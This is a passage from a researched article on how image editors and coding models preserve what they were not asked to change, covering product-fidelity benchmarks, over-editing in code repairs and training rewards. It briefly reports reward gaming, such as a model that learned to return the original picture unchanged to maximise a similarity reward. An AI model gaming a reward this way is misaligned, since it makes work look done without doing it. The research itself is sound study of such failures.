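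This formula does not penalize a missing word, because the word has no match. "FELL ML" would score a perfect 0, although its ordinary CER is 4/11, or 36%. The judge's text score is a useful check, since the judge is told to count missing words as failures. After both training stages, this score had risen for both models, which agrees with the fall in text error.

SFT did little for Qwen. The text error fell by 27%, but the judge rated the text no better and the product slightly less consistent. One likely reason is that the filter caught only damage to text. Another is that the fast editor that made the training pictures was only moderately good, with a text error of 0.607 on the benchmark.

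RL produced most of the fivefold reduction in Qwen's text error. Flux improved much less because it was already good, and gains as small as 0.1 on the judge's scale may partly be noise. Even before training, Flux made fewer text errors than the fully trained Qwen. A shop that mainly needs accurate labels could gain more by choosing Flux than by training Qwen, though the trained Qwen's pictures looked better.

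Other ways of controlling the edit did not reliably help preserve labels. RePlan, which plans regions before editing, had a text error of 0.291 with a Flux editor, about twice that of Flux alone. GPT-Image-1, a 2025 model, had a text error of 0.332 and an overall score of 8.63, slightly below the trained Qwen model's overall score. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-Image-1.

All the benchmark products came from the same process as the training products and had lettering that GPT-Image-1 could already spell. According to the supplement to *ProductConsistency*, the labels are mostly straight and the products mostly face the camera, so the benchmark hardly tests rotated products. Khanna and colleagues also tried three real products. The trained Qwen model did well on two but got some words wrong on the third, a shampoo bottle whose text even people found hard to read.

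### What the caption reward would miss

A caption reward can penalise only damage that changes the caption. Suppose the description of the owner's bottle is "a brushed steel bottle with a black lid and a small mountain logo above the words FELL 750 ML". The table gives invented examples of damage and their likely effects.

| Damage | Would the caption change? | Would the text reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
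| The black lid turns red | Yes | No |
| The neck becomes a tenth narrower | Probably not | No |
| The mountain in the logo gains a second peak | Probably not | No |
| The lettering changes to a similar typeface | Probably not | No |
| The steel becomes slightly darker | Probably not | No |
| "750" becomes "760" | Yes, by one digit | Yes |

Most of these would matter to a brand. A longer caption might mention the number of peaks, but the program reduces the caption to a single vector, and one small detail has little effect on that vector. The text reward covers the wrong digit but not the typeface or the drawing.

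Using the description as the reference is also a problem because GPT-Image-1 may not have followed it exactly, and the filter checked only the words. If the description mentions a copper collar and the picture shows a steel one, an edit that turns the collar copper could get a higher reward than one that keeps it steel. The reward can also penalize correct edits, because the captioning model may well describe steel at sunset as copper.

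Khanna and colleagues compared the caption reward with two alternatives. One was the segmented similarity between the product in the original picture and in the new one. The other was EditReward, an existing model that scores how well an edit follows its instruction and how good it looks. The models trained with these three rewards all started from the same Qwen model after SFT.

| Reward | Text error ↓ | Segmented CLIP ↑ | Product ↑ | Appearance ↑ | Overall ↑ |
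|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward | 0.277 | 0.919 | 8.76 | 8.31 | 8.68 |
| Segmented similarity | 0.207 | 0.954 | 9.09 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| Caption | 0.208 | 0.925 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

Segmented similarity gave the best product scores because the model had learned to return the original picture almost unchanged, which is another case of the no-op. Its overall score was still only 0.2 below the untrained model's, because two of the three parts of that score measure preservation.

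The caption reward doesn't check for the requested scene either, so an unchanged picture should score well on it. It probably didn't cause the same collapse because it is vague. Once the caption matches, copying the original more closely doesn't raise the reward, whereas a similarity score keeps rising until the two pictures are identical.

The caption reward beats EditReward by only 0.03 points overall. Khanna and colleagues give no results for the text reward alone, so it is unclear how much the captions contribute. *TryOnReward* (2026) instead trains a reward model on human scores for pictures of people wearing particular clothes. People score the garment, the person and the picture quality separately from 1 to 5, and masks tie each score to the relevant part of the picture. Such a model can learn to detect a narrow neck or a second peak if the people scoring the examples noticed them.

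### Photoroom's benchmark of 850 products

If a generated image changes a product's collar or zip, a customer may return the item because it doesn't match the picture. Photoroom's *How often do top editing image models maintain product details?*, published in July 2026, tested four models on 850 items of clothing, footwear, jewellery, bags and accessories. Each model received a photograph of each item and had to show the item on a virtual person.

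Ten trained annotators compared the results with the originals, zooming in on both and spending at least 30 seconds on each picture. Each picture had at least three reviewers and failed if any of them flagged a fault. Nano Banana 2 passed 29.0% of the time, Nano Banana Pro 28.2%, GPT Image 2 at its medium setting 27.2% and FLUX.2 Klein 9B 16.8%. With 850 products, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the first three models are effectively tied.

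Distorted logos and text were the most common fault, affecting 20.1% of all pictures from the four models. Missing or altered parts came next, followed by changed patterns and colour shifts. Some pictures failed in cruder ways, such as showing a garment floating in the air or a person with impossible anatomy. These made up about 28% of FLUX.2 Klein's pictures and 4% to 8% of the other models'.

The one-flag rule has a large effect on the pass rate. If three annotators judged independently and each accepted 66% of the pictures, all three would accept 0.66³, or about 29%. If two votes out of three were enough, about 73% would pass. Real annotators agree more often than this because they are looking at the same faults. If they always agreed, a pass rate of 29% under the one-flag rule would also be 29% under majority vote. The majority figure for Nano Banana 2 should therefore lie between 29%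 and 73%. Adding annotators would also lower the one-flag pass rate, to about 13% with five independent annotators.

Photoroom rejected a majority rule after examining cases where only one person had flagged a fault. That person was usually right, and the others had missed something small. This is a good reason to use the strict rule for a product catalogue. But "29% faithful" doesn't mean shoppers would notice something wrong in the other 71%.

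Results look very different when an AI judge scores pictures on a graded scale. In *CommerceGen-Studio*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash score advertising pictures for 400 difficult cases from Alibaba's live shopping traffic. GPT-Image-2 averaged 9.36 out of 10 for product fidelity on edits with one input picture. Both the tasks and the scales differ. A rigid product on a poster is easier to preserve than a shirt on a moving body. The judge's instructions also allow a 9 for negligible defects, one of which could fail a picture at Photoroom. The scoring program also resized every picture to about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels before judging, which makes small faults harder to see.

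Photoroom sells tools for correcting these errors, so it benefits if ordinary models have a low pass rate. Its Fidelity Layer compares each generated picture with the original, describes and locates any fault, then either corrects that area or generates a new picture. It can repeat these steps until it accepts or discards the result. The Fidelity Layer raised Nano Banana 2's pass rate from 29.0% to 38.2%. That gain is too large to be chance, but Photoroom designed both the test and the product.

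The comparison also gives the Fidelity Layer extra attempts. If Nano Banana 2 had two independent attempts at each product and a perfect inspector chose the better one, it would pass about 50% of the time (1 − 0.71²) without any correction. In practice, a difficult product tends to fail repeatedly and no inspector is perfect, so the gain would be smaller. A fairer test would give the plain model the same number of attempts and a simple check. Even with the correction, more than six in ten pictures failed, and Photoroom accepts that this is far from good enough for fully automatic use.

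### Methods that learn the product

Some advertising systems avoid redrawing the product. *Multi-Object Advertisement Creative Generation* (2026) places unmodified products on a blank canvas and uses a mask to generate a background around them. The mask alone sometimes fails to preserve a product's appearance, because the new background can add parts to it. For example, a bottle may keep every original pixel and still gain a handle. The system therefore also makes the background follow the outlines on the canvas.

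Malhi and colleagues instead train a small add-on to the image model for each product. A few photographs are not enough to train it, so their program makes more. A video model generates views of the product from new angles, and an image model gives it new backgrounds. The training set also includes pictures with the same background but a different object, which help the model learn what is not part of the product. Automatic checks discard pictures in which the product's outline has grown or changed.

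They compared this with DreamBooth, the usual method of training on a few photographs, on 100 products. The share of pictures that passed all eight questions rose from 10.0% with DreamBooth to 17.4% with the new method. The share of products with at least one acceptable picture rose from 24.0% to 45.5%, so a shop can gain a lot by generating several pictures and choosing one. Segmented DINO similarity was almost the same for both methods, 0.99 for the new one and 0.98 for DreamBooth, even though people saw a clear difference.

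Training an add-on for every product is expensive for a large shop. Chen and Yang (2026), in *RefAdGen*, presented at the AAAI conference, train one system that handles new products without further training. One network extracts the product's features from its photograph, while a second draws the scene and receives a mask showing where the product should go. At each level of the second network, the program adds two results:

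output = attention to the scene + λ × attention to the product

A higher λ gives the product's features more influence, and the quality of the pictures was stable for any λ above 0.7.

Chen and Yang built their training data by cutting products out of 100,000 advertising pictures. A model can learn to reassemble such pictures by copying the cut-out back, lighting included. To prevent this, they rendered each product from slightly different angles and added noise, shadows and small distortions, so that a direct copy would no longer match the target.

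Using the altered cut-outs lowered FID, where lower is better, from 68.7 to 50.6. It also lowered a measure of difference from the product from 0.30 to 0.26, while the best of four rival methods scored 0.34. In a study, 30 volunteers choosing among the five methods picked RefAdGen's pictures 38.7% of the time, but they judged realism and beauty, not fidelity to the product. All five methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, and Chen and Yang did not measure label text, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would handle the bottle's small print.

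Newer systems for online shops give each protected element its own input. Qin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *InnoAds-Composer*, a system from the retailer JD.com, use separate inputs for the product, the style of the background and the text. CommerceGen-Studio supplies the logo as a separate picture, enlarged because it is often only tens of pixels wide. During RL, a judge scores how well each output follows the instruction (S₁), preserves the product (S₂) and looks (S₃), and the reward is

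reward = ∛(S₁ × S₂ × S₃) − w × text penalty

Because the scores are multiplied, a beautiful picture of the wrong product gets a low total. The text penalty applies only outside the product, so it protects the advertising copy, and only the judge checks the product's label. The finished system scored 9.22 for product fidelity, and GPT-Image-2 scored 9.36 on the same test. But Xu and colleagues do not isolate what protected the product. In their comparison of training stages, the largest late gain in the overall score came from better layout planning.

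Taioli and colleagues use 3D models to teach an image editor to turn a product, since a 3D model can show the correct result from any angle. They trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 on 12,319 examples, mostly furniture, each pairing a photograph of a furnished room with an image of the object on a white background at a stated angle. Training reduced the average angle error from 39° for left views, 19° for front views and 32° for right views to between 1° and 2.4°. They excluded errors above 90° as probable faults in the measuring tool, which may have hidden some objects that really did face the wrong way. PSNR against the correct picture rose from about 12.8 to 19.6 dB, a much closer match but still far from exact.

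### Restoring small details afterwards

If a generated scene shows the right bottle but blurs its label, the image may only need a repair. Sung and colleagues' model takes the finished scene and the original full-size photograph, then enlarges the scene fourfold while correcting the product. They trained it on 40,000 examples in which the damaged product has the same pose as the correct one, so that it learns to fix details without turning the object. On 200 test examples, it scored 0.747 for DINO similarity, compared with 0.717 for the best existing method trained on the same data.

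*RefineAnything* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) works on one region at a time. The user marks the label, and the program cuts out that area with a small margin, enlarges it, redraws it with the original photograph as a guide and pastes it back with softened edges. Enlarging helps because the model's compressed code has a fixed size, even though it adds no information. A label that fills 1% of the picture gets about 1% of the code, but nearly all of it once cut out and enlarged.

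On their benchmark, LPIPS in the repaired region was 0.155, compared with 0.264 for the next-best method, and the rest of the picture stayed almost identical. The training damage came from scribbling on good pictures and having a model fill in the scribbles, so it may not resemble the mistakes that editing models make. A repaired patch can also clash with its surroundings. *OmniRefiner* (2025) says that methods which sharpen local details often get the lighting or texture wrong, and its method corrects the whole picture before the details.

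Photoroom's Brush Fixer similarly lets a user paint over a distorted logo and regenerate only that area from the original. This is practical for the owner's single bottle, because one person can compare one label with one photograph. A shop with 10,000 products needs software to find the faults first, and a text-recognition program will find a misspelt label much more easily than a slightly narrower bottle neck.

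## Fixing code without rewriting it

Code is easier to check than a photograph because programmers can write tests, which run the code and compare its results with the right answers. A model's repair usually counts as successful if the repaired code passes these tests. But tests cover only some inputs, and they don't measure how much of the code the model changed.

Suppose the shop's discount function has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the £32.00 bottle goes up to £40.00 in the sale. The owner has one test, which checks that the function turns 32.00 into 24.00. A model returns this repair:

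```
def sale_price(old_price):
    if old_price <= 0:
        raise ValueError("Price must be positive")
    return round(old_price * (1 - RATE), 2)
```

The last line fixes the bug, and the test passes. The two lines above it look sensible, but they reject a price of zero, which the old function accepted. If the shop gives away a free sticker with each order, the checkout will now crash.

GPT-5.4's 60-line repair of a one-line bug, mentioned earlier, is a larger case of the same problem. It resampled a curve, which none of the tests required. Much smaller repairs also worked. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each, and among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Newer models did not consistently make smaller edits than the ones they replaced.

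### Measuring a repair against the smallest one

Most real bugs have several reasonable fixes, so it is hard to determine how large a repair should have been. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by making the bugs themselves. They took 400 Python problems with correct solutions from BigCodeBench, a public collection, and had a program make one or two small changes to each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. The smallest repair is then known, because it undoes the damage. The functions averaged about ten lines. Half of the repairs changed only one token, and none changed more than two lines.

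Their main measure is the excess edit distance used in the training reward described earlier. It is the model's edit distance minus that of the smallest repair, each divided by the number of tokens in the longer of the two functions compared. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the fix replaces one of them, so the smallest repair has a distance of 1/100. A model that makes the fix but also adds 40 tokens has made 41 edits and produced a 140-token function, so its excess is 41/140 − 1/100, or about 0.28. In a 400-token function, the same 40 tokens would give an excess of only about 0.09, so the measure depends more on the share of the function that changed than on the amount of new code.

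The program removes comments before comparing the functions. A model could therefore delete every comment, including the markers that stop a code generator from erasing a programmer's lines, without changing its score. Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity, which measures how many extra branches and levels of nesting a reader must follow.

As a check on both measures, three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs. Each pair repaired the same function, and the developers didn't know which models had written the repairs. They chose the repair that was easier to review and the one that was more faithful to the original. Leaving out ties, the majority preferred the repair with the lower excess distance in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Added complexity matched the majority less often, in 72.7% and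 69.2% of cases, so the size of the edit predicted the developers' preferences better.

### What one extra clause does

Each model received the problem description and the damaged function, followed by "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." In a second run, the request continued "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The word "complete" may invite additions, but it was in both versions, so it can't explain the difference in their results.

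The table shows six models without extended reasoning and the average over all 50 settings. A setting is a model either with or without extended reasoning. The excess distances again cover only repairs that passed.

| Model | Fixed, plain request (%) | Fixed, with the clause (%) | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 0.070 | 0.056 |
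| GLM 5.1 | 85.8 | 89.8 | 0.109 | 0.066 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0 | 88.0 | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8 | 83.5 | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 0.327 | 0.285 |
| Average of 50 settings | 81.5 | 83.7 | 0.195 | 0.131 |

The clause reduced the excess in every setting and cut added complexity by 26.6% on average. It also raised first-try success by 2.3 percentage points, improving it in 40 of the 50 settings. A likely reason the restriction helped models fix more bugs is that the tests check for the original function's outputs, which unchanged code still produces.

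Stricter wording can work even better. On Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the clause reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines reduced it to 0.024. In each case, the model fixed slightly more bugs than it did with the plain request. The three-line limit suits this benchmark unusually well because no bug in it needs changes to more than two lines, but the same limit would block a repair that needs ten.

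Letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably help. With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. With the clause, it made DeepSeek V3.2's repairs larger. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the average excess rose from 0.108 with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 with 32 billion.

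Models can also over-edit when a bug is easy for them to fix. Some of the bugs shifted the start or end of a slice, which is a section of a list such as `prices[0:5]`. Models fixed 87.4% of these, but their repairs had an average excess of 0.353, the largest for any kind of bug listed by Zhu and colleagues. They suggest that such a small error can look like evidence of a wider problem, such as missing checks on the input.

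GPT-5.5 classified what the extra code did in 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, written by five models. One repair can belong to several categories.

| Kind of over-editing | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 adds data parsing and error handling where one condition needed correcting |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaces a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
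| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 writes one long list to a file instead of one record per line |
| New features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 adds average lines, a legend and a grid to a chart |
| Backup data | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 adds its own list of common words in case the usual one is missing |

Changed outputs are the most worrying category for users. Another program that reads the file one line at a time would stop working, even though the repaired function passes its tests. The 34.7% figure is also the least certain, because five models that classified a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on this category and better on the other four.

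### Other ways to count unnecessary changes

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier measure, ExcessCode, along with CanItEdit, a benchmark of 105 hand-written Python problems. ExcessCode is the share of changed lines that the tests never run. In the repaired `sale_price`, the owner's test runs the `if` line and the last line but not the `raise` line, so ExcessCode is one third.

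A model can add unnecessary code without raising its ExcessCode score. If it had instead inserted `old_price = max(old_price, 1)`, the test would run that line and ExcessCode would be zero, even though customers would pay 75p for the free sticker. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) makes the general objection that a test may execute code the task doesn't require.

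*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also inserts bugs into correct programs, but it uses two separate scores. Edit precision is the share of changed lines that the repair needed, and bug recall is the share of bugs that the model fixed. For each bug, the benchmark puts the model's edits for that bug into an otherwise correct version of the code and runs the tests. If the tests pass, it searches for the smallest part of those edits that still passes. The repair of `sale_price` fixed the bug but needed only one of its three changed lines, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 33%.

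Recall gives credit for partial repairs, whereas a model that fixes three of four bugs fails ordinary tests just like one that fixes none. The table shows results for 484 programs, each with one to three bugs that could cover several lines. Every model had instructions to make minimal edits.

| Model | Programs passing tests (%) | Edit precision (%) | Bug recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
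| GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 60.9 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6 | 37.1 | 59.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 62.3 |

Judged by tests alone, GPT-5.5 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but a much larger share of GPT-5.5's edits was unnecessary. GPT-5.1-Codex got more programs to pass than expected from its recall. Chai and colleagues see this pattern as a sign that a model is rewriting whole programs, because a rewrite can pass the tests without containing a recognisable fix for each bug.

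As in the experiment with the extra clause, the wording of the request mattered. On a sample of single-line bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points when the request no longer asked for minimal edits. When models could try up to three times and see the test results and error messages, more programs passed, but precision stayed the same or fell in most cases. The feedback showed remaining failures but did not identify unnecessary changes. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision.

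### Tests that check only the edit

In these experiments, researchers planted the bugs and knew the right repair. Requests from real users are more varied, and the tests for them are often weaker. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected editing requests that developers had made during their own work. Only one of the 40 models tested scored above 60%.

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited both CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench in *Edit, But Verify*. EDIT-Bench has a median of four tests per problem, and 14 of its 108 original problems have only one. For the typical problem they could run, the tests executed 40% of the file. They then looked more closely at 39 problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. In 59% of these, the tests would not detect unwanted changes elsewhere in the file.

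One request is to add dropout to an image-recognition network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add the right number, change the size of the network's filters without telling the user, and still pass.

The audit also found that five of the 12 leading models, when asked to add a method called `save_table`, deleted the existing `print_table`, which they should have kept. However, low scores on EDIT-Bench don't always reflect bad edits. Of the 15 problems that no model solved, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur trace 11 to faults in the benchmark. One test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, but the correct sum is 7.

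CanItEdit's tests are much more thorough. They run every line of almost every reference solution, and each set must fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur want future benchmarks to do this too, and to test that existing behaviour survives the edit. The faulty `sale_price` correctly returns 0 for a free item, so the shop's owner could quickly add a test that requires the repaired version to do the same, which would have caught the problem with the sticker.

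A model has especially clear reason to keep a user's most recent change, because it shows what the user wants. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) gave models some AI-written code and the first change a developer made to it, then asked for the finished version. On 15 problems written for the test, five large models changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily, and 71% of their errors undid the developer's change. The percentage is rough because there were only 15 problems. In one example, the developer had started typing a comment inside nested loops, and DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote the inner loop and removed the comment.

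### Edits to whole projects

Goel and colleagues studied 7,660 successful patches that 18 recent models wrote as agents, using the patch tools described earlier. Most of the patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. The typical model's patches changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' own patches for the same tasks.

But much of the difference came from tests and documentation. Goel and colleagues define "extra edits" as all changes to tests, plus any other changes not needed to pass the task's tests. Of these, 61% were tests, 13% documentation and only 21% code. They counted a block of changed code as needed if restoring its original lines made a test fail. By this measure, 88.7% of the changed code blocks in the average agent patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in the average developer patch.

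This contradicts the results on small functions less than it seems to, because the method judges whole blocks. In the repaired `sale_price`, the three changed lines are adjacent, so they form one block. Undoing that block brings back the bug, so the method counts all three lines as needed, including the check that crashes the checkout. A 60-line rewrite containing a one-line fix could score just as well. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that blocks mixing necessary and unnecessary lines can mislead.

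The comparison with developers also depends on how strictly the method tests each block. When Goel and colleagues used extra inputs to test the blocks that seemed unnecessary, agents went from 2.3 percentage points above developers to 4.5 points below. But this version also counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, which favours the developers, so it is unclear whether agents or developers write more unnecessary code.

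On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, agents and developers were about level, at 79.7% and 78.5%. Code made up 58% of the extra edits there, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unnecessary code. On SWE-bench Verified, success and unnecessary code were unrelated. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unnecessary code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

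Reviewers can't safely ignore these blocks. Goel and colleagues tested some of the unnecessary ones further and found that 89% of those changed what the program did, for instance by raising an error on some inputs or hiding one. Agents wrote 83% of the unnecessary code while making the fix itself, so deleting debugging leftovers such as temporary files and print statements at the end would remove very little of it.

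Two methods of cleaning up a finished patch were tested. In the first, the model had to justify each part and drop what it couldn't justify. This found 35.5% of the unnecessary code, and 65.7% of what the model dropped was unnecessary. Only 1.8% of the patches no longer solved the task afterward. The second method removed any block of code if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This found 67.3% of the unnecessary code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Both methods seem more useful for suggesting cuts to a reviewer than for deleting code automatically.

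Asking for small patches may also work less well on whole projects than on single functions. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which such instructions barely helped. In a large project, an agent has to decide which files and functions the task involves, so "the original code" is a less precise guide than when the prompt contains only ten lines of code.

### When a larger edit is better

Larger edits can have benefits. Functions can receive missing values and malformed data, and some of GPT-5.4's 60 lines might prevent a crash. Extra tests are particularly useful because they don't change the program's behaviour. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. The added tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the task's own tests missed.

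Sometimes the smallest repair is the wrong one. For example, if a faulty discount calculation appears in five places, it is often better to move it into one shared function than to correct the same sign error five times. Zhu and colleagues leave such restructuring out of their evaluation, so a high excess distance is evidence of over-editing only when a local repair would be enough.

A large repair may be a different valid fix. In a blind audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess, one annotator found unnecessary changes in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternatives and could not decide on four. Repairs with unnecessary changes made up 82.3% of the 96 clear cases, with a 95% interval from 73.5% to 88.6%. On repairs like these, a rule that rejected every large repair would wrongly reject about one in six.

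Useful accidental fixes seem to be much rarer. Chai and colleagues examined repairs that passed the tests and fixed every planted bug but also changed more than necessary. In 1.9% of them, the extra edits fixed a real bug in the reference solution. More often, the model changed code that was already correct.

The argument from robustness also holds only if the model can identify which inputs are mistakes. A price of zero looks like an error to anyone who doesn't know that the stickers are free. The model can correct the sign and mention in its reply that the function accepts negative prices. The owner can then ask for a check that rejects negative prices but allows zero.

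## Training models to preserve

Asking a model to keep most of the code works only when someone remembers to ask. A company that runs its own model can instead train it to make small edits by default. This requires examples of good edits, or a reward function that scores good edits higher than bad ones.

### Examples with a known answer

The surest way to get such examples is to damage finished work and ask the model to repair it, because the original is then the right answer. Zhu and colleagues made both their training and test sets this way. The training errors came from a fixed list of small mistakes, such as shifted list positions and inverted conditions. They kept 20 other kinds of error for testing, including swapping `min` with `max` and `break` with `continue`. A model that has only memorised how to reverse the training errors will do badly on those.

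A model can also plant the bugs. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model write 32 faulty versions of each correct program, kept the four that differed most from one another, and discarded any that still passed the tests. This gave 10,242 faulty programs from 2,869 Python exercises, probably with more variety than a fixed list provides. But a model may rewrite other lines while it plants a bug, and then the original program is no longer the smallest repair.

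The training examples can include correct programs. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) added 1,055 correct programs to 5,274 that had one faulty line each, and rewarded the model for returning the correct ones unchanged. Qwen3.5-4B then left 73.7% of unfamiliar correct programs unchanged, compared with 19.3% when trained only on faulty ones. Its repairs of faulty programs also shrank from 13.8 changed lines to 3.8, but it fixed 50.6% of them instead of 55.1%.

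Real corrections often mix the fix with unrelated tidying. If a programmer corrects a sign and also shortens `old_price` to `p`, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on that correction trains the model to make both changes. In *Less is More*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected about 52,000 pairs, each containing a failed program and the same programmer's later, successful submission for the same exercise. To limit unrelated edits, they ignored comments, dropped pairs that were too dissimilar, and kept each programmer's closest match. Even so, although ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs raised the share of bugs that CodeLlama-7B fixed from 10.7% to 28.1%, the share of its output lines that came unchanged from the input fell from 55.0% to 51.2%.

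One response is to make copying count for more during training. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, match the tokens of each faulty program with those of its correction. A token that appears in both gets a weight w of 2, and any other token gets 1. The model then learns to reduce

loss = Σ (w × −log p) / Σ w

where p is the probability it gives to each correct token. Miscopying a token therefore costs twice as much as getting a new one wrong.

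They tested this on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. With all tokens weighted equally, the model fixed 8.3% of the bugs on the first try, and its successful repairs changed an average of 111 characters. Doubling the weight on copied tokens raised the fix rate to 10.1% and reduced the average change to 81 characters. A weight of 4 gave 8.2% and 107 characters, probably because the model then learned too little about the repairs. Some of these differences may be noise. Ignoring the copied tokens preserved more lines than weighting all tokens equally, which is hard to explain if the weights work as intended.

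Weighting also can't remove an unnecessary change from a training answer, including when the answer is a picture. If an editor that generates training pairs makes the background slightly warmer in color whenever it removes an object, a model trained on those pairs will learn to do the same. Filters catch only the faults they measure, so the text filter in *ProductConsistency* could let a bent bottle through. Creating the input by damaging a real photograph avoids this problem because the original is an exact answer. But a glass pasted onto a table casts no shadow, so a model that learns object removal from such pictures never has to remove a shadow.

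### Four ways to train on the same bugs

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in four ways. With SFT, the model learned to imitate the minimal repairs. With rejection sampling, it wrote eight repairs for each program and learned from the three smallest that passed the tests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used the same candidates in pairs, making the smallest passing repair more likely relative to the largest. Reinforcement learning (RL) scored 16 attempts at each program with the reward described at the start, which credits passing the tests and penalises excess edit distance.

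The last column gives the score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding ability, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Familiar bugs fixed (%) | New bugs fixed (%) | Excess distance, new bugs | Added complexity, new bugs | General coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2 | 45.8 | −0.008 | 0.006 | 17.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2 | 78.0 | 0.107 | 0.501 | 25.7 |
| DPO | 75.2 | 78.7 | 0.092 | 0.348 | 28.0 |
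| RL | 80.2 | 78.2 | 0.050 | 0.185 | 33.2 |

SFT fixed nearly all the bugs on the list but fewer than half of the new ones, and it reduced general coding ability by 14.9 points. This is probably because a program wrote all its training answers, whereas the other three methods learn from repairs the model itself wrote. RL fixed about as many new bugs as DPO and rejection sampling, with roughly half the excess editing, and was the only method that didn't reduce general coding ability.

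A second comparison, on programs with exactly one bug each, includes the untrained model, which fixed 74.5% of the programs with an excess of 0.089. After RL, the model fixed 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. So RL hardly improved the model's ability to repair programs, but it removed nearly three quarters of the unnecessary editing. After DPO, the excess was even lower here, at 0.013, but the model fixed only 64.0%.

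RL used more attempts per program than the other methods, but it kept its advantage when limited to the same eight, fixing 76.3% of the new bugs in the main test with an excess of 0.030. It also works without retraining the whole model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and the largest matrices tested gave almost the same result as full training (79.7% and 0.051). This suggests that the model was learning a preference rather than a new skill.

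After RL, the models also made smaller edits when fixing human-written bugs in another language. On Defects4J bugs confined to one method, Qwen3-4B changed 35.3 tokens per successful repair, down from 51.9, and Qwen3-14B changed 34.5, down from 40.3. Their success rates, which started low at 7.4% and 14.9%, barely changed.

Zhu and colleagues also tried simpler rewards. A model rewarded only for passing tests fixed 73.5% of new bugs, with an excess of 0.189. Adding a penalty for cognitive complexity also did worse than the standard reward, with an excess of 0.151. Rewarding only small edits did surprisingly well, with 77.5% of new bugs fixed and an excess of 0.070. Zhu and colleagues explain that in this data a correct solution is one with minimal edits. That makes sense if the reward measures the distance to the reference repair. If it measures the distance from the damaged program, as the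 standard reward does, a model would score best by changing nothing.

### When a working repair scores below a failed one

Under the standard reward, a failed repair scores −0.2 and a passing one scores 0.1 minus its excess, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one. In a 100-token function with one wrong token, adding 44 unnecessary tokens is enough to push the excess above 0.3. In a 400-token function, it takes 173.

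The ordering matters because this kind of RL, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average for the same input. Suppose 15 of the 16 attempts fail and the last one works but has an excess of 0.35. The working repair scores −0.25, which is below both the average of about −0.203 and the score for returning the broken program unchanged. Training therefore makes the only working repair less likely.

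It seems safer to rank every working repair above every failed one and use size only to choose among those that work. A shop whose checkout is down would rather have a bulky repair than none, and about one in six of the bulky repairs in the audit described earlier were valid alternatives. There is some justification for ranking bulky repairs below failed ones. A failed repair shows up as soon as the tests run, but a bulky one can pass and still change something that no test covers. The model also loses little by avoiding large repairs in this training data, where a small one always exists, but a real bug may not have a small repair.

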